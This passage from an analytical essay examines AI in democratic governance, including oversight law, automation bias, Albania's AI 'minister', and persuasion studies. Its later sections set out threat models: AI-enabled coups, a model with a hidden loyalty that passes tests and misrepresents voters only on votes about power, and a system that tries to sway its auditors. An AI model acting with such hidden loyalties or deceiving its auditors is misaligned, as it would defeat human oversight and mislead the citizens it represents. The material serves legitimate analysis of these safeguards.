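2. Enough understanding and time to judge: the decision-maker knows what information the system used and what it did with it, and has time to look at the case.
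3. Real power to refuse: she can reject the output without the supplier's permission or damage to her career.
4. An obligation to give reasons: she has to explain the decision to those affected, in terms they can dispute.

The four tests of governing concern people's control over a whole system, whereas these conditions concern a single decision. A minister who signs 300 orders without reading them is easy to identify and could refuse to sign, but she hasn't judged any of the orders. A clerk who studies each file for an hour and must then follow the software's score understands the case but has no power over the decision.

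The conditions apply to officials and elected representatives but not to voters, because nobody can demand reasons from someone who votes in a secret ballot. After a referendum, people can question only those who wrote the ballot question and those who carry out the result, so a named person needs to answer for any AI used in either task.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways neither can foresee. Nobody then has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines,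 which he thought unrealistic, or face cases that traditional ideas of responsibility can't resolve.

Suppose a housing office's software learns from past allocations to rank people lower if they have moved often. A woman who has moved four times to escape a violent partner drops to the bottom of the list because of a rule that no programmer wrote, the officials can't see and the council never voted on.

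Even so, somebody chose to use an unpredictable system on people who need homes. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not just on the technology. This seems right for public decisions. A council can know that the software will make mistakes, even if it can't know which ones, so it can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk.

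Assigning responsibility can still be unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for a system they hardly controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A housing official with four minutes per case is in this position if the council names her as the decision-maker and does nothing else.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four things that can be missing: someone to blame, someone who can explain what they did, an official who accounts for it to the public, and people who feel obliged to prevent harm. A compensation fund could pay the woman without finding anyone at fault, but it wouldn't tell her why she lost her place or stop the software from treating the next applicant the same way. This is the best argument for keeping accountable people.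 An organisation can pay damages, but only a person can explain a choice under questioning or be voted out of office, and software has no office, salary or reputation to lose.

Danaher, who worries about algocracy, has also defended some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some choices leave a moral burden whatever is decided, and that delegating them to machines could spare people some of that burden. Deciding who gets a kidney looks like such a choice, but the American kidney rule already spares the surgeon on duty from choosing between two patients, and the people who adopted the rule can still explain and change it.

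### What the law requires

Three international instruments deal with human oversight. They differ in whom they bind and in how they treat systems that only advise.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it applies | Systems that only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Nobody | Adopted in November 2021 | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Covered if the use is high-risk |
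| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States that ratify it | After five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members | Covered if they substantially inform a decision |

The UNESCO Recommendation sets out the broadest principle. It says states should make sure they can always attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and that AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It also advises against giving AI systems legal personality. But an "existing legal entity" can be a company or a ministry, so a state could follow the advice on responsibility without naming any individual.

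Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Particularly when a system makes recommendations, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

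These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who can get public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A system that only advises can be high-risk, since the Act's exemptions mainly cover narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. But a tool that sorts comments on a traffic plan is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if the council relies on its summary. The Act therefore protects benefits applicants more than residents whose opinions a model misreports.

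The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to covering such cases. It requires states to have suitable oversight, and to give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", if those decisions significantly affect their human rights. A distorted summary might not meet that condition. States also have much freedom in how they carry it out.

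European data protection law already limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Automated advice may therefore legally count as a decision if the person receiving it nearly always follows it, and adding a token human signature may not avoid the rule.

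### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, which covers the goods, services and building work the state buys. Corruption in procurement is a long-standing problem in Albania, and Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Until then Diella had been a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The government says people had interacted with it 972,000 times by that September, and the government's website still lists Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

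Albanian law does not support Diella's title of minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. Article 2 of his decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. When journalists asked the president whether the role violated the constitution, he avoided describing it as a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* also reports that the decree made Rama responsible, but dates it to 19 September, while DW dates the cabinet's approval to 15 September.

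Parliament hardly discussed the arrangement. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the speaker ended the debate on the government's programme after 25 minutes. The programme then passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, as Fortune (2025) reports.

A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reported that the government had never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This is compatible with the decree, because running a system is different from answering for each contract it awards. A company that loses a tender needs to know who rejected its bid and why. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for any decisions Diella makes.

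Diella may not have made any such decisions yet. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color. Diella is therefore poor evidence about how well AI awards contracts, and it would be wrong to call it a case of rule by machines. In 2025 the government gave a chatbot a title and announced powers for it before settling who would answer for their use.

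EU law might not have prevented this. The AI Act doesn't list procurement as a high-risk use, and Albania isn't bound by the Act because it is only a candidate for EU membership. DW overstates the Act's scope when it reports that the Act classifies such systems as high-risk and requires a person to sign off every algorithm that influences public administration.

The agency that built and runs Diella has since come under investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but by August 2026 nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

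An actor has also gone to court, saying that the government used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without permission. She couldn't sue Diella, so she named the cabinet, the agency, a private company and Rama as defendants, DW reports. The government denies misusing her likeness.

*Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, called Gjoni. He said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes plans for AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, and for Diella to manage a file on each business so that bidders needn't resubmit the same papers.

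This plan is easier to defend than an incorruptible minister. It would help companies meet the second test of governing, that people can check the output. But it doesn't settle who signs an award or who must explain the decision to the losing bidder. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) notes that no parliamentary body is responsible for the system. It calls for a law that sets out who is legally and administratively responsible, limits the prime minister's control, and creates a public register of the state's AI systems.

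Albania also plans to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates, and are expected to start by the end of 2026. A member who depended on her assistant would still vote in her own name, and voters could still remove her, but it would be harder to tell whether she had understood what she was voting on.

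### When people check and still miss mistakes

Albania's new plan depends on people checking what the software does, as do most laws on AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight lets governments adopt faulty systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan.

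Poland tried human oversight on a large scale. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, as Jędrzej Niklas describes in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). Their reasons included lack of time and fear of their superiors. The low figure suggests that the clerks' power to change the result had little effect in practice, though it doesn't prove that the software was wrong.

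Experts also miss mistakes when they have time to look. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, they rated about 20 per cent correctly. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, but still dropped from 82 to about 45 per cent.

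Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. Those who received some deliberately flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice was sound. The trial was small and did not involve real patients, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

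People can get worse at checking an AI system's output as the system improves, because they have little reason to look closely for errors when it is nearly always right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment with 181 recruiters who assessed job applications. Those who had a more accurate AI system put in less effort and became less accurate than those with a weaker one.

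Not every study finds that people trust machines too much. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment with citizens, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants, surveyed shortly after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, did not show this pattern. Replacing the algorithm with a human adviser may therefore not remove over-reliance, because people may defer to any adviser who seems competent.

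Suppose a housing office gets 2,000 recommendations a month and spends five minutes checking each one. That takes about 167 hours, which is all the working time of one full-time official. Assume also, for illustration, that 3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch a quarter of those. They would then catch 15 of the 60 errors and miss 45, which works out to about 11 hours of checking for each error caught.

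| Assumed share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors | Pass if reviewers catch 25% | Pass if they catch 50% | Pass if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3% | 60 | 45 | 30 | 6 |
| 5% | 100 | 75 | 50 | 10 |

The office might catch more errors if it used the same 167 hours to review only the 400 cases that look riskiest, for 25 minutes each. If those contain 40 of the 60 errors, and the extra time lets reviewers catch three quarters of them, they will catch 30 errors instead of 15. These figures are also assumptions, and the gain depends on someone being able to tell which cases are risky. This approach would also create a legal problem, because nobody would look at the other 1,600 cases and the office could no longer claim that a person decided them.

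The office could estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as long as it removes any they miss before an applicant is affected. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 13 and 41 per cent. That range is wide, but it would rule out the belief that they catch nearly everything.

### Whether citizens accept AI that advises and AI that decides

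People seem to object much less to AI that advises than to AI that decides. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants considered politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated the process and its results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI. They tended to see decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate.

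This finding supports keeping people in charge, but it also shows how a government could gain acceptance without giving them real control. Participants judged a description of an arrangement in which politicians had a role, and had no way to know how often those politicians would disagree with the system. If a politician's presence is enough to reassure people, a politician who approves everything might reassure them just as well.

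Approval also depends on what people know about an arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described uses of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions stressed risks, such as decisions that are hard to understand, contest or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A survey taken soon after a government introduces a fast new service may therefore overstate how many people will still support it once they discover that they can't challenge its decisions.

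Both experiments used short descriptions, and no participant lost a benefit or a home. Still, the results give governments a practical reason to keep people in charge of decisions and to be honest about how much those people do.

### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Written reasons are the most direct way to meet the fourth condition. If the housing official has to explain a refusal, the official has to look at the file, and the applicant learns what to dispute. But a language model can write a fluent reason for either outcome, so a letter no longer proves that anyone thought about the case. As a check, the office could have officials record their own decision and reason in a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. Reasons can also make a bad system look better. In two Dutch experiments, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that explaining an algorithm's decision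 raised people's trust in it. That trust may be deserved, but a false explanation could raise it too.

An office could publish its refusal rates, which cost almost nothing to collect. If the rate fell to zero, councillors would have a warning that officials had stopped judging. But as with the officials who adopted 98 of every 100 recommendations, the figure alone can't show how well they judge. Suppose a system makes 60 errors in 2,000 recommendations and reviewers catch and refuse only 15 of them. Their refusal rate is 0.75 per cent, the same as that of perfect reviewers checking a better system that makes only 15 errors. Officials who know that managers watch the rate could also refuse a few harmless recommendations to raise it. The rate becomes useful when the office publishes it next to the results of its tests with planted errors.

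Appeals correct mistakes that officials missed, but only for people who notice them and have the means to complain. If one in ten of the people affected by the 45 errors appeals and every appeal succeeds, about 40 errors remain. Nobody appeals against an error in her own favour, although someone else may have lost a flat because of it. People who appeal also need protection from intimidation, which an honest algorithm for ranking bids in public tenders would not provide. IntelliNews reports that Albanian prosecutors suspect a businessman was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

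Ratifying a decision by vote gives it an authority that neither software nor officials can supply. Votes suit rules, such as the town's traffic plan or the order of priority for housing, but nobody could hold one on each of 2,000 individual cases a month. Voters can only accept or reject what reaches the ballot, so they can't restore a popular plan that a model left off the shortlist. Most won't have time to check the analysis behind the proposal. A majority can also ratify a rule that treats a minority badly, and although the vote gives that rule some legitimacy, it doesn't make it fairer.

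An expiry date, say two years away, ends the permission to use a system unless the council votes to renew it. Supporters then have to justify continuing, rather than opponents having to organise a campaign to stop the system. The date doesn't help people harmed in the meantime, and renewal can become routine once nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. To have a real choice, the council has to keep some officials allocating flats without the software throughout the two years, and compare their decisions with those made with it before voting.

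## Who controls the system

Several people and organisations usually share control over an AI-assisted process. For example, a council may decide whether its officials keep using a system, but the supplier may be able to change how it works after the vote. Some decisions about the process look too technical to attract attention, and one actor could use such a decision to steer the result without falsifying any votes.

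### Where one actor could steer the process

| Point of control | What abuse would look like | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning the process | A government consults people only where it expects them to agree, or cancels a consultation that is going badly | Opposition members and journalists, if the government publishes a list of planned and cancelled consultations |
| Wording the question | The question takes the disputed point for granted or omits an option | Anyone who reads it before the process starts |
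| Admitting participants | The operator lets in fake accounts, or removes critics as suspected fakes | The people it removed, and auditors who can check identities |
| Choosing the model and its instructions | A hidden instruction makes delegates treat unclear answers as support | Engineers who can read the instructions, and testers who run the same answers on another model |
| Holding the data | An official looks up which residents oppose the mayor | Almost nobody, unless the system logs every search where the operator can't delete it |
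| Publishing results | The organiser holds back an unwelcome figure until after the decision | Outside researchers who have the same data |
| Changing the rules | The operator raises the level of support a proposal needs after seeing early votes | Anyone, if the organiser published dated rules in advance |

The body that commissions a deliberation often also words its question. Aviv Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* says that governments usually convene representative deliberations to answer a specific question. One of its examples is how to cut emissions to 40 per cent of their 1990 level, which leaves the method open but treats the target as settled. Another is whether to continue building nuclear power plants, which leaves the decision open but limits it to one technology. Neither question is dishonest, but a government that wanted to protect its emissions target would choose the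 first.

Technology companies also commission and fund this work. Lazar and Manuali note that critics might dismiss many research projects on language models and democracy as "democracy-washing" because large technology companies paid for them, but they judge the projects on their merits. That is fair to a published method, but funders still influence which methods researchers develop. A supplier can also have a stake in the vote. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) discusses OpenAI's entry into the state's ballot process. A company in that position shouldn't also supply the model that summarises what voters think of its proposal.

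Many decisions come before the choice of a model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions in the development of an AI system that a few people now make but the public could. The first is whether to use AI for the purpose at all. Later ones include which data to collect, how to label them and what to reward in training. Most citizens couldn't choose between technical designs, but they may care about what those designs affect, such as whether anyone can explain the system's output, and expert advocacy groups could speak for them. Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to decide how much weight each group's preferences get, so that experts can't override everyone else with a technical argument. Their framework is mathematical, and they haven't tested it with real participants.

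The model's instructions and the stored data are the hardest parts of the system for outsiders to check. If one company supplies the model, runs the platform and keeps the data, nobody else may have the information needed to discover an abuse.

### When most delegates run on one model

Suppose a million people have AI delegates, and 51 per cent of the delegates support a measure. One provider's model runs 55 per cent of them. The provider updates the model, which makes it a little more cautious about proposals that cost money, and support among those delegates falls by three percentage points. The fall in total support is

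0.55 × 3 = 1.65 points

so support drops to 49.35 per cent and the measure fails. In votes, a majority of 510,000 to 490,000 becomes a minority of 493,500 to 506,500, although only 16,500 delegates have switched. The people they represent haven't changed their minds, and the provider may not even know about the measure.

If support for a measure is m percentage points above 50 per cent and one provider runs a share s of the delegates, the vote is tied when support among those delegates falls by m/s points, and the measure is defeated if it falls further.

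| Provider's share of delegates | Shift that produces a tie when support is 51% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points |
| 25% | 4 points |
| 55% | 1.8 points |
| 100% | 1 point |

No individual owner would notice the change, since each sees only her own delegate. A researcher could easily miss it too if she polled 1,000 delegates before the update and a different 1,000 afterwards, because the margin of error on the difference would be over four points. Running the same 1,000 delegates on both versions is much better. Suppose 50 switch from yes to no and 20 from no to yes. If switching were equally likely in either direction, the gap between the two numbers would rarely exceed 16, so a gap of 30 is strong evidence of a shift. The researcher needs the old version for this test, but the provider may have withdrawn it. A contract could require the provider to keep it available and to make no changes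 in the weeks before a vote.

The test would show that the two versions differ, but not which one represents people better. The update might have corrected a bias towards spending, in which case 49.35 per cent is closer to the truth. To find out, the researcher has to ask the owners of the 70 delegates that switched.

A dominant provider also has power beyond its model's votes, because it could double its price or end the service a week before the vote. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, delegates running on some models had more influence than delegates running on others, so a provider's share of the delegates may understate its effect on a discussion.

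### What stored political profiles make possible

A delegate system records how each named person votes, which a secret ballot prevents, along with her reasons, her doubts and a prediction of how she will vote next. A government could use these profiles to find tenants likely to join a rent strike, and an employer who obtained them could screen out union supporters. The government that collects the data may have no such plans, but the next government will inherit the profiles.

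Removing names gives limited protection when the votes behind an opinion map are published. If people can agree, disagree or pass on 20 statements, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of answers. Real answers cluster, so many people will share some of them, but few participants in a town will have exactly the same 20. A neighbour who knows how someone voted on eight statements may be able to find that person's row in the data and read the other 12. A council could reduce this risk by releasing only totals to the public and letting approved researchers use the full data under supervision.

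Profiles of people can also be used to persuade them. In 2023 Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig imagined Clogger, a campaign machine that would study hundreds of millions of voters individually, much as advertisers use people's browsing history. In Equality by Lot's *Fung and Lessig* (2023), readers debate whether citizens chosen by lot would resist it better. One reader thinks they would, because such citizens hear evidence and deliberate together, while another sees no reason in principle why they should be harder to manipulate. A group chosen by lot has far fewer members than an electorate, so a campaign that knew their names could spend more on each of them.

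### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

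The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers later let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
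|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

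The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. Organisers could therefore weaken this advantage by limiting the length and speed of an AI system's messages, though people would also get fewer true facts.

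Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore gain most by reaching people shortly before a vote or by talking to them repeatedly, though the study didn't test repeated conversations.

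Few people outside a paid study would give a stranger's campaign 14 minutes of attention, but people might give that much to their own delegate, which has a reason to ask about their politics. The experiments didn't test targeting based on stored profiles, so they don't show how much a profile would add. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects could help train persuasion models. A delegate platform that stores its conversations and users' later changes of mind would collect much the same material.

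Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to AI wouldn't distribute this power equally. If both sides of a referendum use the same company's model, the company can still decide which positions the model can be used to argue for. But cheap AI persuasion could help a small charity compete with a richer opponent.

### Participants who don't exist

David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* extends the idea of a machine-run campaign to votes initiated by citizens. Altman has argued that these votes can act as safety valves, because they let people force a vote on an issue that politicians ignore. But if AI cuts the work of organising such a vote from years to days, a small group with money could put a question to a whole country before most people have discussed it.

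The article describes a hypothetical case in a European country in 2029. An AI system with hidden funders finds widespread anxiety about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportation and organises the signatures. Invented mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed workers then argue for the law in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Every official step is legal and real citizens cast every vote, but they formed their opinions in discussions where most of the participants were invented.

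The story is fiction, and the real cases in the article support it only in part. A fabricated recording of a candidate circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election, but that doesn't show that it changed the result. The article also cites the 2016 Brexit vote, which predates today's language models by years. The older system wasn't open to everyone either, since groups that could pay for signatures already had an advantage. The argument is best read as a warning that political influence of this kind becomes cheap.

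Fake participants can do more damage in a consultation than in an election, because many consultations let anyone with an email address take part. Polis is particularly vulnerable because it scores a statement by multiplying the agreement in each opinion group. This protects minorities, but it would also let a small group of fake accounts sharply lower a statement's score. Suppose 45 of 60 people in one group and 30 of 40 in another agree with a statement. Polis adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the size of each group, so the score is 46/62 × 31/42, or about 0.55. Someone then adds 15 fake accounts that vote alike and disagree with the statement. Overall agreement falls only from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the software puts the fakes in a group of their own, it multiplies the score by another 1/17, which reduces it to 0.03.

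Random selection from a list of addresses is a strong defence against fake accounts, because they have no address on the list. Open consultations need identity checks, which exclude some people without documents and may link names to opinions. The Ash Center has published a case study of Taiwan's experiments with digital identity that protects privacy. In principle, such a system can confirm that a participant is a resident who hasn't already taken part, without revealing her identity. It can't prevent a resident from letting an AI system write her answers.

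According to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*, Altman's remedies include a cooling-off period, watermarks on political documents that AI helped to write, and public-interest AI tools. The cooling-off period looks the most useful because persuasion faded quickly in the experiments, but it would also delay urgent petitions. Watermarks work only when people agree to use them.

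### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems that could do their work might not refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust and use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities, such as planning cyberattacks, that nobody else can match.

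A commenter on the forum LessWrong replies that people who used AI to carry out a coup might not keep the power they seized. They would have to trust the AI with great power at a time when they couldn't easily use other people to control it, and if it had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. That wouldn't help everyone else, but the risk gives a would-be ruler a selfish reason for caution. Rival companies and states are another obstacle, because a group doesn't have sole access to powerful AI if its competitors have equally capable systems.

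A national system of AI delegates would give a small group another route to power, one that looks lawful. Whoever controlled the instructions of most delegates could have them vote to extend a president's term, and the record would show millions of citizens in favour. A model's secret loyalty to its controller would be especially hard to detect, because the model could represent people accurately on parking, schools and pensions, pass every test on those subjects, and misrepresent people only when a vote affected the controller's power. Testers would therefore have to include questions about elections, courts and emergency powers. Even then, it would be safer to keep delegates out of votes on such matters, since these votes are few and people can cast them themselves.

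### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is that people direct them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law, so leaders can't ignore them entirely. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far.

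AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens' work and cooperation. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and governments rely heavily on taxing them. If AI systems did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and have less need to listen to its citizens, as happens in some states that live on oil revenue. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice, drafting laws and even knowing what the law is. Companies that gained from these changes could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the changes harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

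Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people want, or end with a few people holding power. Wages might disappear, but people would still own companies and could tax AI's income. He doesn't see how the leaders of states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response, and thinks that handing decisions to AI that really served people could be good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that such scenarios share the assumption that AI will progress without interruption.

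Davidson's reply is more convincing about the leaders than about everyone else. He accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens, and for most people it makes little difference whether the power they lost goes to a machine or to a few hundred owners. People can also keep formal rights after losing the power behind them. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set them. However, kings lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, so their history is poor evidence that people could lose theirs without noticing.

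Davidson suggests that giving each person an AI to represent her political interests could solve many oversight problems. It could tell her that a 900-page bill would cut her pension. But if the government no longer needed her work or taxes, the AI wouldn't give it a reason to care. AI delegates might even make the problem worse if officials relied on them instead of meeting citizens, because people would then lose the organisations and habits they need to put pressure on a government.

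*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A town that lets software schedule its street cleaning is far from this, but a country that could abolish its delegate system only through a vote in which the delegates took part would be much closer. Citizens should therefore be able to end such a system in a vote that counts only the ballots they cast themselves.

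### Don't parties, media and platforms already have this power?

A sceptic could say that people have never directly controlled the political agenda. Party leaders choose candidates, editors choose headlines, and a few companies decide which posts people see. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* contrasts the story that the people are sovereign with the reality of "an elaborate hierarchy of custodians". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* adds that representatives learn little from elections about what voters want. On this view, an AI delegate with a record of its owner's opinions on 200 subjects could free her from having to accept one party's package of positions on all of them.

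The sceptic is right that AI-assisted representation should be compared with real parties and newspapers, not with an ideal democracy. If a friend of the mayor owns a town's only newspaper, an independent opinion map may spread control more widely. But parties have opponents who look for their mistakes, and voters can vote them out. Readers of a biased newspaper can all see the same front page, and its rivals can criticise it. An AI delegate, by contrast, talks privately to each person it represents, so a million people could each receive a slightly slanted explanation without anyone seeing the pattern.

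A newspaper also has to persuade its readers before it can change a vote, whereas a provider can change a delegate's vote directly. The two kinds of influence may also combine, since a social media company that runs the delegates can influence people's opinions and then report them. Competition law and limits on ownership would do more to prevent this than any improvement to the model.

### Safeguards and what they cost

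Open code lets outsiders look for hidden rules, such as one that counts unclear answers as support. Publishing it costs little, but somebody has to pay experts to read it, and attackers can read it too. Reading a platform's code also reveals little about why a model gives a particular answer. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic train a model on principles from the public, admits in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) that it probably couldn't have done so without the original developers. Outsiders also need the model, its instructions, enough computing power to run it, and proof that the published version is the one in use.

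Running several independent models limits the damage any one provider can do. If four providers each ran a quarter of the delegates in the earlier example, a three-point fall in support among one provider's delegates would lower total support by 0.75 points, to 50.25 per cent, and the measure would still pass. A council could also run each delegate on three models and follow the majority. If each model is wrong about 10 per cent of people, the majority is wrong about 2.8 per cent of people when the models' errors are independent, but still about 10 per cent when all three make the same mistakes. Three models cost about three times as much to run, so a council should check how often their errors coincide before it pays for them.

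Separating roles prevents the commissioning body from also wording the question, holding the data and publishing the result. An electoral commission could approve the wording, a university could keep the data, and the statistics office could publish the figures. This takes longer, creates more places for data to leak, and makes it easier for each body to blame another. A small town would probably have to share these arrangements with its neighbours.

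Outside audits can find abuses that participants can't see, such as searches of political profiles. They work better if the auditor chooses the date and can test the live system, and if the supplier can't dismiss the auditor. Audits are expensive, and few people have the skills to do them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, concludes that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly. A clean audit is also weak evidence that a system has no secret loyalty, if that loyalty would appear only in rare cases. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with aims of its own could try to persuade auditors who rely on its explanations.

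Data minimisation (collecting as little data as possible and deleting it early) is the surest protection against surveillance, because nobody can search a profile that doesn't exist. A council could delete interview transcripts 30 days after a decision and keep only the totals. But a delegate would then have to interview its user again before the next vote, and an auditor who arrived after the deletion couldn't check what had happened. The council could give each participant a copy of their own record to take to an auditor if they suspected an error.

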